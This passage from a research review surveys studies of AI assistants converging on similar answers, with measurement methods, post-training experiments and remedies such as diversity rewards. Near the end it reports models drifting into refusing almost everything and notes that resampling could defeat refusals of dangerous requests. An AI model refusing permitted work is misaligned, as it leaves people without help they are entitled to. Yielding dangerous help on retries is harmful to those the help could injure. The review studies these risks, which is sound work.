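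Hedges that mark the less reliable answers would be especially useful where rival assistants make the same mistakes, because users couldn't catch those mistakes by asking a second assistant. If all assistants hedged on nearly everything, their hedges wouldn't help users find the mistakes either.

On a question of pure value, there is no error for a hedge to track, and a statement that people disagree can be judged only by whether it describes the disagreement accurately. The rent-control answer contained both factual claims and value judgments. Its statement that it lacked current figures for the city was a useful hedge because it identified a specific gap that the resident could fill. A hedge such as "The effects may depend on the details" is less useful because it would be true of almost any policy.

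## Comparisons with human writing and web search

Researchers have compared models' answers mainly with web pages and published essays to find what balanced answers leave out. The models' answers cover less than either, but the size of the gap depends on what the researchers count and which people they choose for comparison.

### How to count claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues measured how many different claims a model makes when asked about one topic in many ways. They combined 200 request templates, such as a request for an essay, with 155 topics ranging from universal basic income to K-pop. They tested 27 models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, released between late 2022 and 2025, including GPT-5 but not Claude or Gemini. The models produced 1.7 million responses containing about 70 million claims.

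Another language model split each response into single claims. The sentence "Rent control protects sitting tenants but discourages new building" would become two claims. A program then put claims in the same group only if they implied each other. "Rent control discourages new building" and "Rent control makes developers build less" would share a group. "Rent control discouraged new building in Stockholm" would go in a separate group, because it neither implies the general claim nor follows from it.

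Simply counting the groups would give a claim that a model makes constantly the same weight as one it makes once. Wright and colleagues instead used *Hill-Shannon diversity*, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall in group i, and D is the number of equally common claims that would be just as diverse. If an assistant makes four different claims about rent control 25 times each, D is 4. If a second assistant makes one of its four claims 85 times and the others 5 times each, the exponent is 0.138 + 0.449 = 0.587 and D is about 1.8, so its claims are less than half as diverse as the first assistant's. An assistant that divided its claims evenly among eight meanings would have a D of 8, twice that of the first.

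A sample tends to miss more rare claims when its source is diverse. The researchers therefore estimated each sample's *coverage* from the number of meanings that appeared only once or twice. If 10 meanings appear once and 5 appear twice in a sample of 100 claims, coverage is about 90%, so the next claim has about a 10% chance of being new. The researchers trimmed the models' samples to equal coverage before comparing them.

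### Forty web pages and 27 models

The comparison source was the top 40 Google results for each topic:

| Source | Effective number of different claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, answering from memory | about 940 |
| Average model, given relevant web pages | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

Google search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, the best model. The true gap is probably larger, because the web pages had lower coverage than the models' answers and the researchers had no way to trim them to match. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but 18.7% is how far Google's score is above GPT-5's. GPT-5's score is 15.7% below Google's.

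These figures compare 200 differently worded requests with 40 web pages, so they describe what a whole population might encounter. Few people read that many pages on one topic. Someone who reads one chatbot answer might learn more than someone who reads only the first search result, but the study didn't test this.

More claims also don't necessarily mean more viewpoints. A web page that gives the date, place and ticket price of a concert adds three claims without adding a viewpoint. The researchers didn't check accuracy either, so a false claim could raise a source's score as much as a true one.

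Diversity rose over the three years in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, so newer models aren't necessarily narrower. Giving models web pages to draw on, a method known as *retrieval*, raised the average score by about 70%. The gain was greater for countries whose search results were more diverse, and it could disappear if the web fills up with text from other models.

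Larger models were less diverse. Small models averaged about 219 more effective claims per topic than medium ones, and large models averaged about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more, which narrows the range of what they write about a topic. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes, each of which can count as a new claim.

Diverse claims can still come from a narrow set of sources. The researchers compared models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries and did not significantly favor the local-language articles for any. A person who asks in English about an event in another country may therefore get many facts but little of what people there have written about it.

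The study can't show whether rival companies' models make the same claims, because it scored each model separately. All 27 models had also been post-trained, so the results can't show whether assistant conventions made their claims less diverse.

### Essays on the same debate question

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) did compare rival companies. They collected 1,039 essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a *New York Times* feature in which several invited writers answered the same question, and 448 replies from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a political and literary magazine. The typical essay had about 350 words in the *Times* and 1,150 in *Boston Review*. The researchers left out questions whose answers change quickly.

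They then gave the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, without web access. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and supporting arguments, and judged how much each pair of arguments overlapped. Two of the researchers checked 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and each agreed with the model 93% of the time on whether the overlap was substantial.

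An argument counted as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with any other argument in its group. If five writers argue A, A, B, C and D, three of the five arguments are unique, for a rate of 60%. The average rates were:

| Arguments compared | Unique among human writers | Unique among models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
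| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

If one of the five models stood alone in a debate, that debate's rate would be at least 20%, so an average of 3.4% means this happened in no more than about one in six *Times* debates. Of the models' arguments, 77% substantially overlapped with an argument by a human writer in the same debate.

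The 3.4% probably understates the variety users would see. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the researchers chose one representative argument for each model. A model that argued A in three essays and B in two would count only as arguing A, while every human writer's argument counted.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain the result. The comparison was repeated on six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some of them too recent to be in several of the models' training data. In these forums, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of model arguments. The gap is smaller than in the *Times* debates but still large.

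### Are Americans too obsessed with cleanliness?

Nine people answered this question in the *Times*. The table shows how many of them made each argument, how many models made it by default, and how many models made it in at least one essay when the researchers asked for variety. The table leaves out some of the human arguments.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models by default (of 5) | Models asked for variety (of 5) |
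|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but give up the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social pressures in the 19th century started the obsession, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of hygiene differ between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rigid control in suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
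| Religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Obsessive sterilization isolates people from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans are dangerously inconsistent about hygiene between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who consulted all five models would have read the same sensible compromise five times. The omission of the hand-washing argument seems important, because that argument challenges the idea that Americans care too much about hygiene and has practical consequences. The omission of the essay on religious purification is harder to call a loss for someone who wanted a direct answer, but a count of unique arguments treats both omissions the same.

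A debate about overcrowded national parks is a closer parallel to the worry about omitted housing policies. One of the four human writers proposed raising entrance fees to reduce crowding and pay for overdue maintenance. None of the five models made that its main argument, even when the researchers asked for variety, though a model might have mentioned fees as a supporting point.

Some of the shared arguments present two sides, as a convention of balance would encourage. For example, essays from all five models included the argument that Silicon Valley's influence in Washington could modernize government but might weaken democratic accountability or oversight. The convention may have contributed to this agreement, but the essays alone aren't enough to tell whether it did.

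### What happens when someone asks for variety

The researchers also asked each model to write as many essays as there were human writers, all in one go, and to make them as different as possible. This greatly increased variety within a model's output. The share of unique main arguments was 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, compared with 62% for human writers.

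Each model's set of essays covered only 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments in the *Times* debates. Between 40% and 52% of the models' arguments matched none of the human writers' arguments. Some of those may still be common views, since a debate with five writers can't include everyone's opinion.

Few residents with a question about rent control would request five essays with different central claims, although a student or a speechwriter might.

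### Same conclusion, same reasons

Kim, Chang and colleagues tested whether models that agree on a conclusion support it with different arguments, as human writers can. They examined 16 *Times* debates in which several human writers and all five models had made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' (see the table of unique arguments).

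The size of the gap between models and people depends on how much overlap counts as repetition. If only equivalent arguments count, 94.9% of the human arguments and 60.6% of the models' are unique. The models look much less repetitive by this standard than by a looser one, but they still repeat each other more than people do.

People's reasons were often more concrete than models'. One human writer suggested that companies could prevent security breaches with complex passwords and frequent software patches. A model wrote that breaches create "significant externalities", meaning costs that fall on outsiders. The model's point is valid but harder to act on or check. Models also reused supporting points on opposite sides of a question about twice as often as people did (12.7% of cases compared with 6.5%).

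A tendency to stay neutral can't explain most of the agreement. On yes-or-no questions, about 91% of the models' default essays took a side, and 63.4% expressed a strong position, compared with 76.1% of human essays. These percentages are rough because the automatic labels matched one researcher's hand labels on only 70% of a 20-essay sample.

The models' essays also resembled each other in structure. After a supporting paragraph in a *Times* essay, models moved to a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people, who more often continued with further support. This is the weakest finding, because the automatic labels for each paragraph's function exactly matched the human labels only about half the time. It is also the closest to pure style, although moving quickly to a proposal can leave less room for evidence.

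### Automatic graders prefer common arguments

Post-training could make this convergence worse if the programs that grade answers give familiar arguments higher scores. Developers often use *reward models*, which predict how highly people would rate an answer, to score far more answers than people could read. Kim, Chang and colleagues tested three reward models (one built for creative writing) and three methods that use a language model as a judge.

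All six graders preferred essays whose main argument also appeared elsewhere in the group. Among human essays, the common argument won in 59% to 75% of debates, depending on the grader. The 59% came from the creative-writing model and could be due to chance. Among the models' more varied essays, the common argument won in 62% to 72% of debates.

The graders also tended to favor essays by models. When a person and a model made the same main argument, the two general reward models favored the model's essay in every debate, and the three judging methods did so in 89% to 96% of debates. The creative-writing reward model was evenly split.

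An argument may be common because it is good or because it answers the question directly, so a preference for common arguments isn't necessarily a defect. The preference becomes a problem if training always rewards the most common of several good answers. These results make that plausible, but the researchers didn't train a model with the graders, and companies may use different graders.

### Are invited essayists a fair comparison?

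A newspaper editor who invites five people to debate rent control might include a landlord, a tenant organizer and an economist because they are likely to disagree. Five randomly chosen residents would probably repeat each other more, so the 65.3% figure partly reflects editors' choices.

Models that received only the question had no such editor, so the request for varied essays is a fairer comparison, and there the gap in uniqueness was much smaller. The finding that a model covers only half of the human arguments also seems less damning when human writers are compared with each other. Only about 35% of the human arguments had a match in a sample of up to four other writers, while a model asked for variety matched about half. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts individual arguments and the other counts groups of matching ones, but a second panel of invited writers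 might also have missed much of what the first panel wrote.

The results on supporting arguments are harder to attribute to the choice of writers, because those essays all had the same conclusion. The researchers also gave models a human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and asked them to write from that person's perspective. When one model wrote as several people, only 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique. Assigning the models different roles narrowed the gap with human writers by less than a third.

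Invited writers are the right comparison for someone who would otherwise have read the whole debate in the *Times*, but someone who would have read one column or asked a neighbor may hear more sides from an assistant. Kim, Chang and colleagues didn't try to show that the human essays were more accurate or persuasive, so their comparison is only about variety.

### Why a similarity score needs a null

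Other researchers measure the similarity of whole answers instead of extracting arguments. They represent each answer as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and calculate how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This score, called *cosine similarity*, is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 100 real requests with many possible answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". The study covered more than 70 models, with detailed results for 25, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

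Those seemingly high scores mean little without a *null*, the score to expect if the effect in question were absent. Jiang and colleagues reported that randomly paired answers, mostly to different requests, scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two relevant answers to the same request would score higher, even if they contradicted each other. Wright and colleagues reported a score of 0.94 between the statement that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and its negation.

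In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculated a stricter null from answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea twice, once by grouping their embeddings and once by having a language model read them.

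| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs from one model | not reported | 61% |

Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar form. However, 61% is still roughly two to three times the share for different ideas, so some repetition remains. The share for different ideas may also be too high a baseline, because all the answers came from models and could share a style that raises their similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues obtained the 61% with a sampling method meant to increase variety, and their usual settings gave at least as much similarity.

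The evidence for agreement between models is weaker. Their average similarity ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from an average of about eight of the 25 models. That number would be one if the models' answers were completely separate, and about 22 if the 50 answers were drawn at random. Nobody has measured what it would be for 25 diverse writers.

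### Rivers, weavers and a missing human baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues also challenged the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, that metaphors about time formed two groups, rivers and weavers. In the shared answers, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used anything related to weaving. In 750 new answers from 15 models, some of which offered several metaphors, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. The two-group description was therefore wrong, but river metaphors still dominated. Among new answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors, calculated with the Hill-Shannon diversity formula, was 1.86.

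Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it made the models look more alike than most topics would. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* makes more cautious claims than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes two visually prominent regions on a two-dimensional plot and notes that the randomly paired answers aren't a matched baseline.

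Neither team compared its results with human answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might also favor that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid participants online, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline.

### Answers that either match or don't

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided similarity thresholds by asking for one-word answers, which either match or don't, apart from minor differences such as plurals and spelling. The survey put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 developers, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers about trees. When asked for any word at all, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

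Parikh compared 20 of the categories with older surveys of American students, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. For example, 31% of students named oak first. For 14 categories, Parikh also gave each model one vote, so that repeated answers from one model couldn't inflate the result. The most common answer received 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of people's.

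The comparison isn't exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could and Parikh used only their first answer. Naming a tree is also very different from advising a city on housing. Still, the survey is good evidence that different models often make the same choice when many would be equally correct, and it doesn't rely on a measure of similarity between longer texts.

### Repeated wording, repeated claims and missing arguments

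Assistants can repeat each other's wording without omitting anything important. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases, which does buyers little harm. Assistants can also make the same claims in entirely different words, and a comparison of phrases would not detect this.

An assistant can make varied claims and still leave out an argument. For example, it could describe the history, wildlife and finances of national parks in detail without suggesting higher entrance fees, which would leave the reader with one less policy to consider.

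The studies differ in which of these they measure and in whether they compare companies:

| Comparison | What it measures | Does it compare companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, models and web search | Variety of claims | No, it scores each model separately |
| Jiang and colleagues, answers from one model | A mixture of wording, topic and ideas | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, answers from different models | The same mixture | Yes, but some pairs are from one company |
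| Parikh, one vote per model | Identical choices | Yes, but many models share a developer |
| Kim, Chang and colleagues, default essays | Shared arguments | Yes, five companies |
| Kim, Chang and colleagues, varied essays | Human arguments that models miss | Each model separately, then all five together |

The reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind* still found two to three times more repetition, but within single models. This is stronger evidence that a model repeats itself than that rival companies' models agree. The best evidence that they agree on substance is the set of default essays, in which five companies' models mostly made the same main arguments.

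Consulting models from several companies helps a user who asks for variety. Together, the five models' varied essays covered 73.9% of the distinct human arguments in the *Times* debates, compared with 50% to 55% for one model. They included 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made.

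## Experiments that change a model's training or instructions

Comparing models' answers with newspaper essays can show that the answers are narrow, but not why. Some developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it, so researchers can look for a cause by asking both the same question.

### Climate solutions before and after post-training

Peter and colleagues studied eight families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. They compared base models of roughly 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions and with much larger post-trained models. They asked each model to describe in one sentence, for example, the most promising concrete solution to the climate crisis. Combining four adjectives, four nouns and four goals gave 64 versions of the request, and each model answered every version 50 times.

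A language model then picked out the key terms in each answer. The researchers sorted some of the terms into 48 topics by hand, and a program sorted the rest with about 89% accuracy.

The base models used the most varied terms. Post-trained models of the same size used a narrower range, and larger post-trained models used a narrower range still. Renewable energy and energy efficiency gained the most prominence, while nuclear energy, alternative economic systems (including green finance and basic income) and socio-political approaches such as collective action became less prominent. One Gemma 2 base model proposed transforming society and treating climate change as a problem of economic justice, but its post-trained version recommended renewable energy and carbon capture.

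As a group, four newer, low-cost models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick) mentioned nuclear energy much more often than the older post-trained models did, and they promoted carbon pricing more. But they left out alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches even more consistently, and their overall range was no wider than that of the small post-trained models. Evidently, some options can return in a later generation while others become rarer. The reason is unclear, because most of these newer models have no public base version to compare them with.

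### What a log-odds ratio of 3.8 means

The most striking number in the study is a log-odds ratio of 3.8 for renewable energy. Peter and colleagues describe this as making the topic almost 50 times more likely to appear, which is a common misreading. The ratio applies to odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × e^3.8 ≈ old odds × 45

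If a topic appears in 10% of answers, its odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 5, which is a probability of 83%, so the topic becomes about eight times as common, not 45 times. A topic that starts above roughly 2% can't become 45 times as common, because it would have to appear in more than 100% of answers.

The researchers repeated the test with 64 requests about ending poverty and homelessness. The table converts the main results from both tests into percentages, using an invented starting point of 10% for every topic:

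| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 3.8 | 45 | 83% |
| Nuclear energy | −2.0 | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 | 75% |
| Job retraining | 2.4 | 11 | 55% |
| Reform of landlords' role | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

These are still large changes. A resident who asked a base model about homelessness would sometimes read about changing the rules for landlords, but one who asked a large assistant hardly ever would.

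The figure of 3.8 also combines the effects of size and post-training, because it compares a large post-trained model with a small base model. Some of the large models, including those from Llama and Mistral, also came from later releases. Renewable energy still gained when the two models were the same size, but less. The poverty test compared only small base models with large post-trained ones, so none of its results can separate the effects of size and training.

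### Other explanations for the shift

Post-trained models got an instruction, while base models had to continue a sentence that began "If I had to describe", which sounds like the start of an opinion piece and might have drawn out more political answers. The wording of the request also caused at least one misunderstanding, when a post-trained OLMo model was asked for a "concrete" solution and recommended a building made of reinforced concrete.

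Asking for the best solution in a single sentence also encourages narrow answers. A model with a sensible answer will repeat it, and most experts would expect that answer to include renewable energy. The same model might also mention nuclear energy and carbon pricing if it had a full page.

More importantly for this dispute, the study treats post-training as a single step, so it can't separate the effects of training in caution from those of the rest. One-sentence answers leave little room for hedging or presenting a second side, so these habits can't have displaced other policies here. Training in caution might still steer a model away from political proposals in general. But universal basic income, a large and contested reform, was one of the topics that gained most, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

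### Which stage of training narrows answers most

Post-training often has three stages: *supervised fine-tuning* on example answers, *preference training* on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers, these are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity after each stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer publishes a copy from every stage. One branch of the family, Think, reasons at length before it answers, and another, Instruct, answers directly. The researchers collected 16 answers to each request across 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity remained:

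| After this stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| Preference training | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Compared with the base model, supervised fine-tuning removed the most diversity in both branches. But the developer built Instruct from the Think model that had already been fine-tuned this way, so Instruct went through a second round of example answers. That round raised diversity from 38% to 62%. The largest drop after that came from preference training.

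The likely reason is that two related AI models wrote the examples for Think, while those for Instruct came from a wider mix of sources. If so, an assistant can become narrow by imitating another assistant, before any rater has expressed a preference. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so this explanation is an inference.

Models that skipped the first two stages and went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept far more diversity, 93% of the base's on average. But they got only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems right at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. The choice of method also matters within a stage. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on school mathematics in two ways, and three measures of diversity moved in opposite directions.

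### Fewer mistakes, or fewer good answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with an answer key to measure how much of the narrowing remained when they compared only correct answers. On mathematics problems, 57% to 64% remained. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% did, so nearly all of the narrowing there came from removing errors. The same check is impossible on the questions that matter most to the monoculture view, such as rent control, because they have no answer key.

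The experiment also measured variety of wording and variety of meaning separately. Think's stories scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 for the base model's, but only 0.20 for variety of meaning, down from 0.54. Judged by wording alone, the assistant would have seemed more diverse than the base model. An automated judge also preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so most people reading a single story would probably be better off with an assistant's.

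Think lost 78% of its diversity on a set of conversations about values and contested topics. Its answers to the same question still contradicted one another fairly often, and more often than Instruct's did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's contradictions reflected different points of view or just inconsistency. They also couldn't tell which views had disappeared.

Each stage mixes many kinds of training, so these results don't show how much narrowing comes from teaching a model to refuse, give balanced answers or hedge. They do weaken the idea that safety training must be the main cause, because imitating a small number of teachers is enough to narrow a model's answers, whatever they teach.

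### Paying a model to differ from itself

If training narrows answers, different training might widen them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the score used in reinforcement learning. Their method, called DARLING, has the model write several answers to each request. A classifier groups together the answers that mean the same thing. Each answer's score is then its quality multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it:

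score = quality × (number of different answers / number of other answers)

Suppose a model writes four answers to a question about housing costs, each with a quality of 0.9. Two recommend rent subsidies, one recommends public housing and one recommends co-operatives. Each answer's score is its quality multiplied by the fraction of the other answers it differs from. The public housing and co-operative answers differ from all three others, so each scores 0.9. The subsidy answers each differ from only two of the three, so each scores 0.6. Training then makes the less common answers more likely. An unusual answer of poor quality still scores low, because its score can't exceed its quality.

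The researchers compared DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning on two Llama models:

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Distinct answers per request | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| 8 billion parameters | Win rate for quality | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | Distinct answers per request | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
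| 70 billion parameters | Win rate for quality | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |

Ordinary training improved both models but made their answers less varied. DARLING improved them further without reducing variety. When asked four times for one shop that sells leather wallets, the larger Llama model's answer had been Amazon every time. After DARLING, its four answers included three different brands. The method also works against automatic graders' bias toward common arguments.

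This kind of variety appears across answers rather than within each one. If a hundred residents asked about housing costs, the town would hear of more policies, but each resident would still hear of only one or two, picked at random. That seems fine for wallets, but for a policy question, a single answer with a longer list might serve people better, and DARLING doesn't reward that.

### Answers that raters never see

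Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that models can learn less from human raters because raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between answers to everyday requests. The answers reflected different values: tradition and religion versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression.

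People's choices varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models nearly all leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers for a rater to choose from, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one reflected security only 30% of the time.

The two figures rose considerably, to 60% and 53%, when the researchers told the model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". The instruction didn't mention tradition or security.

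A wider choice of answers also made training work. The researchers used preference training to move a 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards traditional values, with another AI model standing in for the raters. They then checked how often the result was more traditional than the original, where 50% would mean no change. Training on four answers that one model wrote separately gave 50%, and training on answers from 21 different models gave only 53%. Training on answers that one model wrote together, with instructions to make them different, gave 82%. Collecting answers from more companies helped much less than asking a single model for variety, as one would expect if the companies' models favour similar values.

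Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Developers can use it to train models on a wider range of preferences.

One result in the survey makes the models' narrowness look less serious. Each person could also choose a default answer from Llama, which received 61% of Americans' choices and 35% of Indians' choices. Random choice among the four options would give 25%. The main analysis left these choices out because the default usually had the same leaning as one of the other answers. Many people seem content with the standard answer even when they can see alternatives, whether for its values or for how it is written.

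### When raters disagree

*Pluralistic alignment* covers attempts to make models reflect differences in people's values. A model might present several reasonable views in one answer, adopt a particular outlook on request, or vary its answers in proportion to opinion in a population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) takes the last approach and notes that researchers have often measured how far models are from human opinion but seldom tried to train a model to match the spread of that opinion.

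If 60% of a city favored rent control, an assistant that exactly matched the spread of opinion there would support it in six conversations out of ten and oppose it in the other four. Residents as a group would hear both sides in the right proportion, but a resident who asked once would hear only one side.

A more modest approach is to stop discarding disagreement among raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to requests about gender. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, handling the disagreements in different ways:

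| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than following the majority did. Each answer had about three raters, so keeping every rating also provided more training data. That can't explain much of the advantage, since averaging leaves only one rating per answer and did almost as well. The two best methods both count the minority's ratings. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it very offensive, a majority vote discards the third person's rating.

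This result suggests that listening to more people need not weaken protection, but it covers only offensive language, not dangerous instructions. What counts as harm also depends on who does the rating. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic.

### Specialist models and brainstorming

Peter and colleagues tested two remedies for the narrowing they had found in climate answers. One was ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions. Its key terms were more varied than those of any other post-trained group, and its mix of topics came closest to that of the base models. ClimateGPT still tended to leave out alternative economic systems.

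Peter and colleagues conclude that a variety of specialized models could preserve ideas that a few general ones lose. But ClimateGPT is only one model, and it differs from the others in age, size and training, so specialization may not explain its wider range of ideas. A specialized model could also favor its maker's interests, as one trained by an oil company or a campaign group might.

The other remedy was to change the instructions. The four newer models listed 15 ideas, revised the list to make the ideas bolder and more different, and then answered the original question. Renewable energy appeared somewhat less often, and clean transportation also became less common. Mentions of alternative economic systems recovered a little, though most answers still left them out. Requests for varied essays and access to web pages had larger effects in the comparisons with human writing and web search,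 but in this test the models had to condense their 15 ideas into one sentence.

### Several models learning from one another

AI-written text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train later models. This could narrow models further with each generation. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether having several models slows this narrowing. The researchers trained one small model on a fixed amount of Wikipedia text, or divided the same text among 2, 4 or 16 copies of that model. Each group then generated new text, pooled it and trained on it, for ten rounds. After every round, the researchers measured how well the models predicted real text that was not in their training data.

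A single model did best at first because it had all the data. It lost its lead by the third or fourth round, and a group of four did best over the full ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text, but it improved in later rounds. Adding 10% real text in each round helped every group, and having several models remained an advantage. A lone model declined more when it was larger.

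The experiment supports variety between models as protection against decay, but the models were tiny by current standards and differed only because they had learned from separate text, whereas rival companies train on much of the same web. Hodel and West counted four models as four distinct sources, but the studies of correlated errors suggest that four commercial assistants may be equivalent to fewer than two. Hodel and West also measured how accurately the models predicted text, and a group of models could keep predicting Wikipedia well even if all of them left out housing co-operatives.

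### Measuring range and harm together

A remedy is only attractive if it widens answers without making dangerous ones more common. None of these five studies measured both:

| Study | Did it measure the range of answers? | Did it measure harmful output? |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Yes, distinct answers | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, values represented | No |
| Peter and colleagues | Yes, topics mentioned | No |
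| Hodel and West | No, only accuracy in predicting text | No |
| Ali and colleagues | No, each model gave one fixed answer per request | Yes, toxicity |

The gap is widest on high-stakes subjects. When Zhang and colleagues generated the standard requests for Community Alignment, they told the model to avoid health, safety, hate speech, misinformation and politics. Raters could bring up these subjects themselves, but the standard requests show most clearly how people disagree, because many people answered the same ones. The training experiments also showed that a clumsy attempt at variety can produce over-refusal. When the researchers used narrow sets of answers to push models towards traditional or security-minded values, some models drifted into refusing, and a few ended up saying "no" to almost everything.

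Pursuing diversity for its own sake could also bring back toxic material, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge. Methods like DARLING, which reward a model for answering the same request in different ways, pose a more specific danger. Suppose an assistant refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.95^10). For dangerous requests, an assistant that always gives the same answer is safer, because trying again achieves nothing.

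A better experiment would train four versions of one base model, with and without safety examples and with and without a reward for diversity. Researchers could then give each version dangerous requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and open policy questions, repeating each one many times. If removing the safety examples left the policy answers just as narrow, safety training would not be the cause. If the diversity reward led the model to suggest more policies but give no more dangerous help, developers could increase diversity without sacrificing safety.

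Rewarding variety only on questions where it is harmless might work, but the model would have to tell a biology student's question from an attacker's, a judgment assistants already get wrong when they refuse too much.

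## Experiments on readers and writers

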